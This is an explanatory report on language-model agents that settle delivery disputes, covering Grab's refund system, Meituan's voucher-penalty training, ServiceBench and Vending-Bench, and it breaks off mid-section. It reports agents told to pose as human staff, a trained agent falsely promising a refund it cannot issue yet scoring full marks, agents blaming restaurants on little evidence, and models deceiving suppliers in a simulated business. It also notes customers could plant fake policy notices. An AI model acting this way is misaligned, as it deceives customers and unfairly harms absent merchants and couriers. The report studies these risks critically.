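# Safety risks of language-model agents that settle disputes between customers, merchants and couriers

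## How does a delivery app settle a dispute with a language model?

Food-delivery platforms such as DoorDash, Uber Eats and, in Southeast Asia, Grab let customers order from a restaurant or shop through an app and have a courier bring the order to the door. When a side dish is missing, the soup arrives cold or the bag goes to the wrong building, the customer complains in the app, and the platform has to decide what the customer gets back and who pays for it. Fixed rules and support staff used to handle these decisions, but platforms now leave a growing share of them to language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language.

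These models look up the order, work out an amount and pay it, and the money may come out of the earnings of a restaurant that took no part in the conversation. This raises safety questions because a model that acts on one person's account of events can deprive someone else of money or work, and the company that runs the model also gains or loses depending on the decision.

### Who pays whom, and who sees what

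Four parties have a stake in an order. The customer pays the platform for the food, plus fees. The merchant, a restaurant or shop, receives the price of the food less a commission. The courier is paid for the trip, and the platform keeps the rest. In its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026), DoorDash reports its revenue as what it collects from customers less what it passes on to merchants and couriers. It typically pays couriers by active time or by the task, and the amount depends partly on the time, distance and desirability of the trip. In 2025, more than 9 million couriers earned over $20 billion, while DoorDash's revenue was $13.7 billion.

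For accounting purposes, DoorDash acts on the merchant's behalf when it sells the food and, in the vast majority of cases, on the customer's behalf when it arranges the delivery. So when a merchant and a customer dispute a missing item, DoorDash is judging between two parties it also acts for.

The app also has its own money at stake, and its margins are thin. Grab (2026) reported deliveries worth $4,249 million for the second quarter of 2026 and revenue of $531 million from that business, including advertising, or about 12.5 cents for each dollar of orders. Adjusted EBITDA, a measure of operating profit before interest, tax and depreciation, was 2.3% of order value. On an average order of $12, Grab would therefore take in $1.50 and make a profit of about 28 cents. It would need the profit from about eleven such orders to cover a $3 refund it paid itself.

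Nobody sees the food all the way from the kitchen to the customer. Kitchen staff see what goes into the bag, and the customer sees what comes out. The courier sees only a closed bag if the restaurant seals it, as Uber Eats' *Managing order errors efficiently* recommends. The platform sees none of this directly, but it has records of the order, the times, the courier's location and the past behaviour of everyone involved. Uber Eats keeps a history of each customer's refund requests and flags couriers whose deliveries lead to many missing-item reports. It also treats a wrong order as suspicious if the courier delivered it far from the address or in less than half the estimated time.

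The merchant sees less of the dispute. *Why am I redirected to Grabfood or foodpanda customer service*, a McDonald's help page for Singapore, says that the chain has no access to either platform's ordering system and that customers must take complaints to the platform. A restaurant can therefore know the most about how an order was packed and still have no part in the first conversation about what was in the bag.

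### The steps of a case

An agent here is a language model that can look up records and take actions as well as converse. *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025), an announcement from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, gives the example of an agent that checks an order's status, processes a refund and updates the customer's record with no human involved. The Model Context Protocol is a standard way to connect a model to the tools for such tasks. The model writes a structured request, such as one to refund a given amount on an order. Ordinary software carries out the request, and the model reads the result before continuing.

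*trajectory-judge* (2026), a paper on grading agents by the steps they take as well as by their results, gives an online retailer's refund agent eight duties. The agent must verify who the customer is, look up the order before judging it, read the refund policy for that item, and confirm that the customer is eligible before refunding any money. It must refund exactly the amount that the eligibility check authorised. If the customer is not eligible, it must escalate the case to a human who has the power to decide it. The last two duties concern honesty. The agent may act only on details that came from the request or from something it looked up, and it may tell the customer only what those findings support.

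Nothing on that list requires the agent to find out who caused the problem. A retailer that sells its own stock often doesn't need to know, since it owes the customer the same refund whichever of its packers made the mistake. On a delivery platform, the packer, the courier and the company holding the money are separate parties, so settling a dispute also involves working out who caused the problem.

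A dispute begins when the customer submits a complaint through a form or a chat. The evidence consists of the customer's description, sometimes a photo, and the platform's records. The liability decision then establishes who caused the problem. The remedy is what the customer receives, such as a full or partial refund, a voucher or an apology. Next, the platform decides who bears the cost. If it takes all or part of a refund out of the merchant's payout, that is a merchant debit. Anyone who thinks the result is wrong can then appeal.

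An agent can do most of this in a single chat with one party. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), a paper from the Chinese platform Meituan, includes a test conversation with a simulated customer. The agent asked for a photo, established that the customer had opened the meal ten minutes after it arrived, held the restaurant responsible and offered a voucher worth 5 units.

For merchants, the appeal is often the first chance to give their side. Uber Eats' *How to solve order errors* directs them to a dispute form, where they give a reason and can attach photos or video. They have 30 days from the date of the order, although the debit may not appear until a later week's report. Uber Eats aims to resolve disputes within about an hour but does not guarantee a reversal. Grab also lets merchants dispute a refund. If it agrees to reimburse the merchant, it usually processes the payment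 within a week of the merchant's report, and the money should reach the merchant's bank account the following week.

### Why a refund need not mean blame

The remedy depends on whether the customer got what they paid for, and liability depends on who caused the problem if they did not. A platform can refund a customer when it is confident that the order went wrong, even if it has no idea who was responsible.

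In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), a simulation study, the complaint-handling agent's instructions set different conditions for three remedies. Whatever the cause, the agent may offer a refund of up to the amount paid if the company did not deliver the service as promised, the product was defective or the problem was severe. It may offer compensation for a loss that the failure caused only if the loss is significant and the problem lies on the company's side. It may offer goodwill if the company is at fault or the customer has suffered a significant impact. In delivery disputes, a goodwill payment is usually compensation that the agent may choose to offer but no fixed rule requires.

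Asking whether the fault was on "the company's side" is a crude test for a delivery app. It separates a mistake from the customer's bad luck, but it doesn't distinguish between a restaurant that forgot an item, a courier who dropped it and a platform that sent the courier to the wrong street.

Uber Eats divides the cost of order errors between itself and merchants in more detail. Its merchant pages describe the rules but do not state how far a language model applies them. The downloadable report it gives each merchant has one row for every order error, with separate columns for the customer's refund, the charge to the merchant and the amount that Uber covers. If food arrives cold or damaged with one of Uber's couriers, the customer may get a refund and the restaurant pays nothing. Uber also pays the full cost of any credits it gives a customer as goodwill, whether instead of a refund or on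 top of one.

Under some rules, whether the merchant is charged does not depend on fault. If a customer reports an error more than 96 hours after ordering, Uber Eats may still refund the customer but will not charge the merchant, even if the merchant did leave out an item. The same applies to orders delivered by a flagged courier. The platform has decided that the evidence in these cases is too old or too doubtful to justify charging the merchant, which seems sensible.

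When Uber Eats blames the merchant, it may have to infer what happened. For example, a courier may be carrying several orders when one customer reports receiving entirely the wrong food. If the courier had swapped two bags, a second customer would probably complain too, so Uber Eats lists the error as chargeable to the restaurant when no other customer in the batch reports a problem. This reasoning is decent, but it depends on the second customer bothering to complain. The company's British terms were more open about relying on its own judgement. *Order Errors (updated April 2024)* (2024) allowed Uber Eats to charge a merchant for an incorrect order if, in its "reasonable judgement", the merchant was at fault.

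Deciding refunds separately from liability costs the platform money, because it pays for any refund where no one is found at fault. Skipping the liability decision and debiting the merchant by default is cheaper for the platform.

### Grab's refund system

Grab has published one of the more detailed accounts of a working system, which handles the common complaint of a missing or wrong item. Grab needed a way to price partial losses. Its database stores a set meal as a single item with a single price, so there is no listed price for a missing dessert or for one missing nugget out of nine. The older automated system favoured customers and often refunded the whole item, which Grab concedes was unfair to merchants. The alternative was to send each partial case to staff, which caused long waits and a backlog.

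Before building anything, Grab tested whether customers would report that only part of an item was missing if the app let them. It added a "partially missing" option, with room for photos and a description, and sent the resulting tickets to staff. Around 20% of all missing-item reports concerned part of an item. Grab concluded that customers were reporting honestly.

That conclusion is broader than Grab's evidence supports. The trial shows that many customers will claim for part of a meal when the app lets them, but Grab does not describe how it checked whether the part was really missing. Staff were also reading the tickets at the time, and people may behave differently once they learn that software approves the refund and nobody looks at the photo.

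The system that followed works in three steps. When a customer writes that a muffin was missing from a breakfast set, the model first sorts the complaint. Complaints that suggest a health risk or a serious quality problem, such as mould, undercooked food or a foreign object, go to a human. If part of an item is missing and that part has no price of its own, the model then searches the restaurant's full current menu for the same thing sold separately. If it finds a muffin, it can work from that price.

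If the menu has no exact match for the missing item, the model looks for the closest equivalent. In Grab's example, it might match a portion of speciality fries to standard onion rings. It then uses the price of the equivalent to calculate what Grab calls a proportionate refund. The customer gets the full price back if the meal makes no sense without the missing part, as when a noodle soup arrives without its broth.

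A language model suits Grab's disputes because customers describe the same loss in many different ways, menus follow no common pattern, and no one could write rules in advance saying which component of every dish is essential. But the model's flexibility can also lead to mistakes. It has to judge whether a missing sauce is minor or essential to the dish, and the restaurant's money depends on that judgement.

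The system runs in most of Grab's markets, and the company credits it with reducing manual tickets by roughly 32,000 a month. Like the 20% from the trial, this figure comes from Grab. It includes every ticket that staff no longer handle, whether or not the model got the refund right. Grab attributes the fall to better accuracy but doesn't publish an error rate, the number of merchants' disputes or the total number of tickets.

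Grab's account of the system doesn't mention couriers. It attributes missing items to mistakes in busy kitchens, and the system's three steps only sort the complaint and set the amount. Grab tells merchants in *Managing Refunds* that it may issue refunds on their behalf when a mistake happens "during order preparation". Grab may well have other checks that catch items lost during delivery, but the published design has no step for finding out what happened to the muffin.

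### The missing muffin

Suppose a restaurant sells a breakfast set for 12. The items cost 16 when bought separately, and the muffin alone costs 4. A customer finds the muffin missing and complains. An agent could choose from at least three refunds.

| Refund | Basis | What the customer ends up paying | Restaurant's sale, before commission, if it bears the refund | Platform's cost if it bears the refund |
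|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The whole set | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | The muffin's own menu price | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | The muffin's share of the set price: 4/16 × 12 | 9 | 9 | 3 |

With a refund of 12, the customer gets the rest of the breakfast for free. If the platform debits the merchant, the restaurant loses the whole sale over one missing muffin. It may also have to pay commission on that sale. Uber Eats, for example, keeps its full service fee on an order even when it takes back the price of the food.

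The choice between 4 and 3 is closer. A replacement muffin costs 4, but the customer paid only 3 for the missing one, because the set sells at a quarter off and the muffin carries its share of the discount. A refund of 3 would leave the customer 1 short of the price of another muffin and save that 1 for whoever bears the refund. A reasonable person could defend either amount, though refunding the menu price gives a strange result when more is missing. If the bag held only the muffin, the missing items would cost 12 on the menu, so the customer would get back the full price of the set and still have a muffin. Refunding the missing items' share of the set price would return 9.

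Uber Eats charges the merchant the separate menu price of a missing part, which here is 4, or a proportional amount when no price is available. Grab does not publish its exact formula. It describes looking up the muffin's price as a single item, which suggests 4, but it also calls the result proportionate, which could mean 3. If the restaurant sold no muffins separately and the model chose a croissant priced at 5 as the closest match, the refund might be 5. If the model judged the muffin essential to the set, the refund would be 12.

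The dispute is no longer only about pricing if the merchant says that the kitchen packed the muffin and the courier says that the bag stayed sealed all the way to the door. Those two statements and the customer's complaint cannot all be true. If the courier is right, either the kitchen forgot the muffin or the customer is mistaken or lying. If the merchant is right, either the muffin disappeared on the way or the customer's claim is false. A photo of the open bag without a muffin is weak evidence, because it would look the same if someone had already eaten the muffin, and the customer could also have faked it.

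Only the customer is in the chat. The merchant and the courier are absent parties, even though the decision affects their money or standing. Unless the platform has built a step that asks them, the agent will never learn that anyone claims to have packed the muffin, or that there was a seal. It has only a polite and plausible complaint, a photo and a menu.

The model could refund 3 or 4, make no finding against anyone and leave the cost with the platform. At Grab's average rate, the platform earned 1.50 in revenue on this order, so even a refund of 3 would cost it twice that. The model could instead debit the merchant, which would spare the platform the cost but in effect hold the merchant liable on one side's evidence. The courier pays nothing in either case. But on a platform that counts missing-item reports, as Uber Eats does, the complaint may still go on the courier's record, and the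 platform will flag a courier who gets enough of them.

Companies in many industries besides food delivery can now buy off-the-shelf agents that issue refunds themselves. On 30 November 2026 AWS announced an upgrade to its customer-service system. *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (Wheatley, 2026) describes how an agent in the upgraded system verifies the order, confirms that the customer received the wrong item, generates the return address and issues the refund. The agent turns to a human only when the sum exceeds a limit the company has approved in advance or when the case needs human judgement. The upgrade also includes tools that grade agents and identify those that hand too many cases to staff. Grab is piloting a conversational support agent in some of its services and plans to extend it to more.

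## Whose interests is the agent trained to serve?

A language model learns to handle complaints partly from the scores it gets in training. People or software grade its conversations, and the training process adjusts the model to do more of whatever scored well. The company that runs the training decides what to score. If the score ignores a restaurant's losses, the scoring won't teach the agent to avoid causing them, though the agent may still avoid them because of its written instructions or earlier training.

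Meituan, which runs one of China's largest food-delivery apps, has published an unusual amount about how it scores its agents. Its customers already use one system, and its researchers have built an experimental agent that must keep the compensation it offers within a budget.

### Meituan's live system

Meituan calls its live system WOWService. A main agent chats with the customer and brings in specialised sub-agents when needed. One reads the photos that customers send. When the main agent requests a phone call, one sub-agent works out the details, another places the call and a third collects the outcome. The main agent keeps control of the conversation and decides whether to use the sub-agents' results.

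Phone calls could help absent parties, since the agent could ask a restaurant whether the muffin went into the bag. Meituan recognises that its cases can involve customers, merchants and couriers, but it describes no rule that the agent must call the merchant or courier before settling a complaint. Its test of the calling feature graded whether the information was correct, whether the agent followed the calling procedure and whether it understood what the customer wanted. The average score rose from 57 to 80, but an agent could score well on all three criteria without hearing the restaurant's side.

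Meituan first trains a general language model further on customer-service text, then on examples of good replies. Next, it uses pairs of replies to train the model to prefer the better one in each pair. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies and a scoring system rewards the good ones.

For the training stage that uses pairs of replies, Meituan listed eight faults it wanted to remove. Most are ordinary bad service, such as repeating a script, inventing facts or asking for details the customer has already given. Two are failures to offer compensation, either when the agent should do so unprompted or when there is a clear signal to compensate.

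Customers therefore have some protection against an agent that refuses to pay, but the training barely reduced failures to pay due compensation. Meituan collected examples of each type of fault and measured how often the model handled them correctly before and after training. The rate rose from about 66% to 100% for incorrect solutions and from 85% to 97.5% for invented facts. For failure to pay due compensation, it rose only from 27.8% to 29.6%, so the retrained agent still got about seven in ten of those sampled cases wrong.

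The list has no matching fault for charging the wrong party. Elsewhere in the system, however, Meituan's quality checks rate a mistaken refund as more serious than a clumsy but acceptable reply, and its reinforcement learning gives more credit to a solution that matches the standard answer. But the standard answer presumably follows Meituan's own policy, so these measures protect merchants only as far as the policy does.

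Meituan also wants its agent to hand fewer customers over to staff. A falling handover rate alone doesn't show whether the agent is solving more problems or keeping cases it should pass on.

Meituan tests accuracy and conversation quality, among other things, but its headline results are for customer satisfaction. It reports two metrics, User Satisfaction Metric 1 and User Satisfaction Metric 2, without defining either. The first, for which lower is better, fell from 52.9% to 25.4% after Meituan retrained the model on its own good and bad conversations, and the second rose from 27.2% to 52.7%. Meituan reports no equivalent figures for merchants or couriers. In one scenario involving couriers, reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 70.8% to 71.9%. The satisfaction and accuracy results can't be compared directly, but satisfaction may be easier to improve.

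Meituan hopes that future versions will see problems from the user's perspective and become "trusted partners in users' daily lives". That aim is attractive for a personal assistant but odd for a system that may also have to decide whether the user or the restaurant is right.

### A budget for vouchers

*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, a paper by Meituan's researchers, examines the opposite problem, an agent that pays too readily. It argues that training usually counts any resolved complaint as a success, even if the agent gave away money it didn't need to. Its method, InteractCS-RL, penalizes the agent for each payment. The paper tests the method on simulated complaints about late, damaged, missing and wrong food, and doesn't report using it in the app.

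At each turn, the experimental agent can keep talking or issue a voucher, with a limit of one voucher per conversation. It cannot give refunds. Its instructions are to balance customer satisfaction with cost control, and they include the line "Compensation is NOT mandatory for any user." They also require it to pose as a human member of staff and never reveal that it is an AI. In the researchers' communication test, 4 of the 28 points depend on hiding the agent's identity.

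The customers in these conversations are language models too. The researchers drew 43 personalities from anonymised service records, ranging from patient and polite to hostile, and gave each simulated customer an aim. For example, some will accept nothing but a full refund, while others mainly want someone to acknowledge the problem. After the conversation, the simulated customer rates its satisfaction.

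The researchers write the goal of training as a maximisation with a limit:

maximise J_R, subject to J_C ≤ δ

J_R is the agent's expected reward, J_C is its expected cost, and δ is the upper limit on J_C. Here the cost is the voucher rate, the share of conversations in which the agent issues a voucher, and δ is 30%.

To apply this limit during training, they build it into the score for each of the agent's turns:

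score = R_O + R_P − λ × I(voucher)

R_O is the customer's satisfaction at the end of the conversation. R_P is a conduct score from another language model, which marks the turn 0, 0.5 or 1 against each of several written principles. I(voucher) is 1 if the agent issues a voucher on that turn and 0 otherwise, so the last term takes λ points off the score whenever the agent issues one. The agent attempts each case four times, and training makes the turns that scored above average more likely.

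The size of λ changes as training goes on. It starts at zero, and the software updates it after each batch of conversations by measuring the error e, which is the current voucher rate minus 30%:

new λ = old λ + K_P × e + K_I × (sum of errors so far) + K_D × (latest change in e)

The three K values are constants that set how strongly λ reacts to the error, and the software keeps λ between 0 and 5. If the agent issues vouchers in 40% of conversations, the error is 10 percentage points, so λ rises and vouchers become less attractive in the next batch. If the rate drops to 25%, the error becomes negative and λ falls. The other two terms correct errors that persist and stop λ from swinging too far. Engineers use the same kind of controller to hold a room at a set temperature.

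This controller responds to the budget and ignores how many customers have valid complaints. The researchers also trained an agent with a limit of 20%, and its voucher rate settled at around 20%, compared with about 28% under the 30% limit. They describe no other difference between the two runs. A platform that wanted to spend less could lower δ, and customers with valid complaints would have no way of knowing.

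### Fewer vouchers and happier simulated customers

The researchers tested their agents three times on 80 simulated customers, in an easy and a hard version of the test. The hard version has more uncooperative customers, and most of them insist on a refund. In the table, "14B" and "7B" mean models with 14 billion and 7 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

| Agent (hard version) | Voucher rate | Satisfaction out of 5 |
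|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 70.0% | 1.91 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 76.7% | 1.96 |
| Qwen3-235B | 91.9% | 1.73 |
| LongCat-Flash | 93.3% | 2.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 77.5% | 2.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after InteractCS-RL | 30.8% | 2.74 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, before training | 37.9% | 1.88 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, after InteractCS-RL | 27.5% | 3.05 |

The four large models at the top, which had none of this training, gave vouchers in 70% to 93% of conversations. The trained 14B agent gave them in 27.5% and still left customers more satisfied. The large models date from 2025, and newer ones may keep to a budget better.

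Comparing the trained agent with the large models makes training seem to have cut its spending more than it did. The 14B model's voucher rate was only 37.9% before training, so training lowered it by about ten percentage points. On the easy version, the rate started at 29.6%, which was already within the limit. The rise in satisfaction from 1.88 to 3.05 is more impressive, although 3.05 out of 5 is still a middling score. The trained 7B agent narrowly missed the limit on the hard version and exceeded it on the easy one, at 34.6%.

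Most customers in the hard version want a refund and reject anything else, but the agent can only give a voucher, so even the most generous models had unhappy customers. The trained agents must have gained most of their extra customer satisfaction from how they handled the conversation. Some of this was presumably good service, such as asking sensible questions and not repeating the same apology.

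An agent can also calm a customer down by promising something it can't deliver. In one published conversation, a customer complains of dry food, refuses to send a photo and demands a refund. The trained 7B agent eventually replies that it will "initiate the refund process immediately", although it cannot issue refunds and its instructions forbid promises it can't keep. The grading rules list refund promises as a fault, yet the conversation scored 12 out of 12 for logic, and the researchers praise the agent for avoiding an unauthorised refund. In a separate example, the model that scores conduct gave zero on every principle to a turn with a similar promise, so the scoring can catch this mistake, but not reliably.

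The customer in that conversation gave a satisfaction score of only 2, so the promise did little to create goodwill. But an agent could still benefit from such promises under the researchers' measure of satisfaction, because the simulated customer gives its rating when the chat ends, days before a real customer would discover that the money never arrived.

The researchers also trained the smaller 7B agent without the cost term, by fixing λ at zero. This agent gave vouchers in 38.8% of conversations and scored 2.60 for satisfaction, compared with 30.8% and 2.74 with the cost term. The researchers conclude that an agent without the cost term overpays to maximise satisfaction. But satisfaction was slightly lower without the term, so the additional vouchers don't seem to have raised it. The difference in satisfaction is small, and some of it may be chance, since the full agent's score varied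 by about 0.10 between runs.

Too strong a penalty seems to hurt customers. When the researchers kept λ fixed instead of adjusting it, the voucher rate fell to 24.6% and satisfaction to 2.52, the lowest in this set of tests.

Most of the fall in the 7B agent's voucher rate had little to do with the penalty. Before training, the agent gave vouchers in 77.5% of conversations. Training it on the conduct score alone lowered the rate to 41.2%, and training it to imitate about 2,000 good examples from Meituan's service records gave a similar rate, 41.7%. The penalty accounts for roughly the last eight points, from 38.8% to 30.8%. This last drop is the worrying one, because the penalty applies whenever the agent pays, whereas under the conduct principles it at least matters whether the agent had grounds to pay.

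### Two customers who are owed the same

The penalty is the same whether or not the customer deserved the voucher, and it is the same for a voucher of 50 as for a voucher of 5. As a result, the agent has a reason to save vouchers for the conversations where they raise satisfaction most.

Suppose two customers receive the same cold meal, send equally good photos and deserve the same voucher. One is patient and largely content with an apology, while the other is insistent and stays angry until the agent offers something. In the table, satisfaction is on a scale from 0 to 1, λ is 0.3, and the conduct score is assumed to be the same whether or not the agent pays.

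| | Patient customer | Insistent customer |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with an apology only | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Satisfaction with a voucher | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Gain from the voucher | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Gain after subtracting λ | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Action with the higher score | Apologise | Issue the voucher |

For any λ between 0.1 and 0.5, the agent scores better by paying only the insistent customer. This is an inference from the formula with invented numbers, and the researchers didn't test a pair like this. It also holds only if the insistent customer would accept a voucher. A customer who accepts only a refund, like many in the hard version, would gain little from a voucher, and the agent would do better to save it.

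The conduct score could change this result. Under one of its principles, the agent loses marks if it keeps apologising after the customer has given enough information or is clearly waiting for a solution. That would help the patient customer, especially if they make it obvious that they are waiting. Under another principle, the agent should offer friendly customers compensation unprompted, to build loyalty, once it has confirmed that they weren't at fault. With hostile customers, it should firmly refuse unreasonable demands and move quickly to end the conflict. If these principles outweighed the penalty, the patient customer might be the one who gets paid. Either way, the remedy depends partly on the customer's temperament, although the loss is the same.

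The conversations in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* hint at the same problem. In the cold-crepe case, the agent had already decided that the restaurant was responsible, but at first it only thanked the customer and promised to pass on the feedback. It offered the 5-unit voucher only after the customer asked what could be done. A customer who didn't ask would probably have received nothing.

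Another customer, whose pudding was cold, received nothing. That may have been fair, since the customer turned down a replacement and only wanted the restaurant to know. The two cases aren't properly comparable, because the pudding customer also sent no photo and dealt with the larger agent. But in the crepe case, the agent did wait for a request before it paid.

### Blaming the restaurant costs the agent nothing

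The agent's reward formula has no term for a merchant's or courier's loss. The agent loses points for issuing vouchers but not for holding a restaurant liable, as long as the model that scores the agent's conduct accepts the decision.

The pudding case shows that the agent may blame someone on little evidence. The customer had ordered a chocolate pudding, French toast and an iced drink, and complained that the pudding was cold. The agent asked whether the toast was affected too, and the customer said it was fine. The platform's records contained one message from the courier, who had arrived and wanted the building number. The agent took this as a sign of a normal delivery, told the customer that the restaurant had probably prepared the pudding cold, and promised to report the problem to the restaurant.

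There are other possible explanations. The pudding might have cooled faster than the toast or sat next to the iced drink in the bag. The courier might have spent a while looking for the right building, or the restaurant might serve that pudding cold. The agent didn't check how long the delivery took or ask the restaurant anything. It told the customer only that the restaurant was "likely" at fault, but it still promised the customer, who had sent no photo, a report about the restaurant. The researchers describe this as a systematic investigation of the root cause, and the conversation received full marks for communication and logic.

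The conduct principles give merchants some protection. Under one of them, a turn scores zero if the agent admits fault on behalf of the platform or a merchant without conclusive evidence. But the customer's own photo can count as that evidence, and the principle doesn't require the agent to ask for the restaurant's account, so the agent can still decide after hearing only from the customer.

The voucher penalty may make this worse. An agent that wants to satisfy a customer without paying can offer sympathy, an explanation or a promise to raise the matter with someone else. Blaming the restaurant makes all three easier. The researchers didn't measure whether agents blame merchants more often as λ rises, so this is only a plausible side effect. A mistaken finding harms nobody in the simulation, but on a real platform it could lead to a merchant debit or a mark on a courier's record.

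Meituan could measure the problem with the tools it already has. Its simulated cases include details such as the type of food problem, the delivery time and the state of the packaging. It could decide in advance who caused each problem, hide this from the agent and use it only for scoring. It could then subtract points when the agent blames the wrong party, and apply the voucher penalty only when the customer wasn't owed anything. This would be much harder on a live platform, because often nobody knows what happened.

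A better formula would still depend on simulated customers and on a language model that awards the marks. The researchers acknowledge that real customers may behave in ways their simulator doesn't capture, and that the model may give higher marks to certain writing styles. The refund promise that received full marks for logic suggests that this second problem occurs in practice.

### Do developers' own rules protect absent parties?

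A platform can also build its agent on a model that another company has trained. Some of these companies publish rules for how their models should treat different people. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the constitution distinguishes between Claude's principals, the parties whose instructions Claude should weigh. They include Anthropic, the operators that build products on Claude, and the users who talk to it.

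On a delivery app, the platform would be the operator and the customer in the chat would be the user. The restaurant and the courier have neither role while the customer is complaining. If the restaurant later appeals in a separate chat, it becomes the user, with the customer now absent.

Restaurants probably shouldn't be principals in a customer's complaint, since they could then instruct the agent to refuse the refund. But a party's interests can deserve weight even if it has no right to give instructions. The constitution generally ranks ethics above helpfulness, which gives Claude a reason not to help a platform or a customer by treating a restaurant unfairly. How much this helps depends on whether the model detects that a friendly offer to one person is also a decision against another. In the pudding case, only the customer was in the chat, so an agent that was considerate to everyone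 there would still not have considered the restaurant.

These rules have much less force when a platform trains a model itself. Meituan builds WOWService on its own LongCat model, and the experimental agents started as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, so Anthropic's constitution applies to neither. Alibaba releases Qwen2.5's parameters for download, which allowed Meituan to retrain the model with its own scoring formula.

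Some of the original developer's training may survive this process. The InteractCS-RL method includes a small penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Such penalties help to preserve earlier behaviour, both good and bad, but they still allow large changes. The 7B model went from issuing vouchers in 77.5% of hard conversations to 30.8%.

A platform that rents a model without changing its training can still give it a commercial goal through its instructions. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests how models behave with such a goal by having them run a simulated vending-machine business for a year and scoring them on their final bank balance.

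In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), three recent models each ran the benchmark's vending business six times, starting with $500. All three deceived their suppliers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed to. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and xAI's Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments and made this a written policy. Anthropic had published its constitution eight months earlier, so such a document doesn't guarantee that a model will treat outsiders honestly when its task is to make money.

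Dishonesty didn't necessarily increase earnings. GPT-6 Sol finished with an average of $14,428, but Claude Opus 5.5 made only $9,235, less than the older Claude Opus 5 had earned. Andon Labs also found that the three models didn't collude with one another.

This is weak evidence of how the same models would treat a restaurant in a refund dispute. A model running a whole business for profit has far more freedom than one handling complaints under a written refund policy, and a platform's software can block actions that break its rules. But a business's suppliers deal with the agent directly and can challenge a false claim about what they agreed to, whereas a restaurant that isn't in the chat can't correct anything until the debit appears on its statement.

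## Can customers or merchants talk the agent into a bad decision?

An agent that settles disputes depends heavily on what people tell it, and those people usually have money at stake. The customer whose breakfast set arrived without its muffin might want the full 12 back instead of 3 or 4. They could plead or get angry until the agent raises its offer. They could lie, for example by saying the bag was empty. Or they could write something that the model mistakes for an instruction from the platform, such as a notice that the refund rules have changed.

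An agent can resist pressure by sticking to its policy, but this protects it much less against lies, because a false story that fits the policy qualifies for a refund. If the agent mistakes a message for an instruction, it may start following different rules.

### Offers before questions

*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* tests agents on customers who are upset but have a real complaint. Its benchmark, ServiceBench, contains 2,500 scenarios in 184 complaint categories, covering airlines, hotels, restaurants, retail, and ride-hailing and delivery. The researchers built the scenarios from public complaints on the social network X. The ride-hailing and delivery scenarios come from messages to Uber's and Lyft's support accounts, so they include car rides as well as deliveries.

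A language model plays the customer. It has the whole story but reveals it gradually, and how much it reveals depends on how the agent responds. The agent starts with a short summary of the complaint and the company's record of the case. The conversation ends when the customer accepts the outcome or gives up.

GPT-5 then grades each conversation from 1 to 5 on three kinds of justice. Interactional justice is how well the agent treated the customer, which includes responding to the particular complaint instead of reciting stock apologies. Procedural justice is whether the process was clear and credible. The agent should explain what it knows, what is still uncertain and what will happen next. Distributive justice is whether the result was fair, given the failure, its effect on the customer and the company's responsibility. An agent can refuse an excessive demand and still score well on distributive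 justice.

These are the results for ride-hailing and delivery. Goodwill is the average amount offered, in US dollars.

| Agent | Interactional | Procedural | Distributive | Average score | Customers who accepted | Goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.68 | 3.51 | 4.06 | 3.75 | 90% | 18.1 |
| GPT-5 | 3.23 | 3.46 | 3.90 | 3.53 | 97% | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.86 | 2.94 | 3.29 | 3.03 | 87% | 37.8 |
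| GPT-4o | 2.73 | 2.66 | 3.33 | 2.91 | 72% | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.51 | 2.43 | 3.26 | 2.73 | 54% | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.32 | 2.39 | 2.94 | 2.55 | 72% | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.19 | 2.17 | 2.78 | 2.38 | 52% | 19.6 |

Larger goodwill offers didn't reliably lead to better results. Qwen3-32B offered about twice as much goodwill as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and scored lower on every measure. Llama 3.3 70B offered $6.0 on average and Gemini 2.5 Flash offered $21.1, yet more of Llama's customers accepted the outcome. All of these models except DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which came out in April 2026, are at least a year old.

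The agents also offered goodwill early in the conversation. The researchers split each customer's story into separate facts and counted how many the customer had shared when the agent first offered it. Qwen3-32B made an offer in its first reply in 92% of conversations, when the customer had shared less than a fifth of the facts. GPT-4o mini did so in 63%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro more often waited until its second reply, but on average customers had shared only 26% of the facts by its first offer.

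That figure probably overstates how much the agents needed to know, because the customers' stories run to about 290 words and some of the detail wouldn't change what anyone should receive. But a second test suggests that the missing information did matter. When the researchers gave agents the full story from the start, scores rose on all three kinds of justice, and goodwill payments rose moderately. So the early offers, which agents made before they knew the full story, weren't too generous on average.

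The models seemed able to tell a serious complaint from a mild one. GPT-5 offered about $42 for the mildest group of complaints and $60 for the most serious, and most other models showed a similar pattern. They were weaker at finding out what had happened.

The researchers worked with service professionals to write step-by-step guidance for handling complaints, and this helped. With it, GPT-5's average score across a mix of industries rose from 3.45 to 3.92, while its average goodwill payment fell from $53.80 to $52.58. DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved by almost as much and paid slightly less. Llama 3.3 70B also improved, but its average payment nearly doubled, from $10.66 to $19.80, which may be reasonable since it had been offering so little.

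When the researchers added examples of past cases to the procedures, GPT-5's score fell back to 3.58. They suspect the models had trouble reconciling the examples with the general instructions.

### How pressure moves an offer

ServiceBench also varies how customers behave. Agents tended to wait for passive customers to volunteer information instead of asking for it, and to give in too much to aggressive customers.

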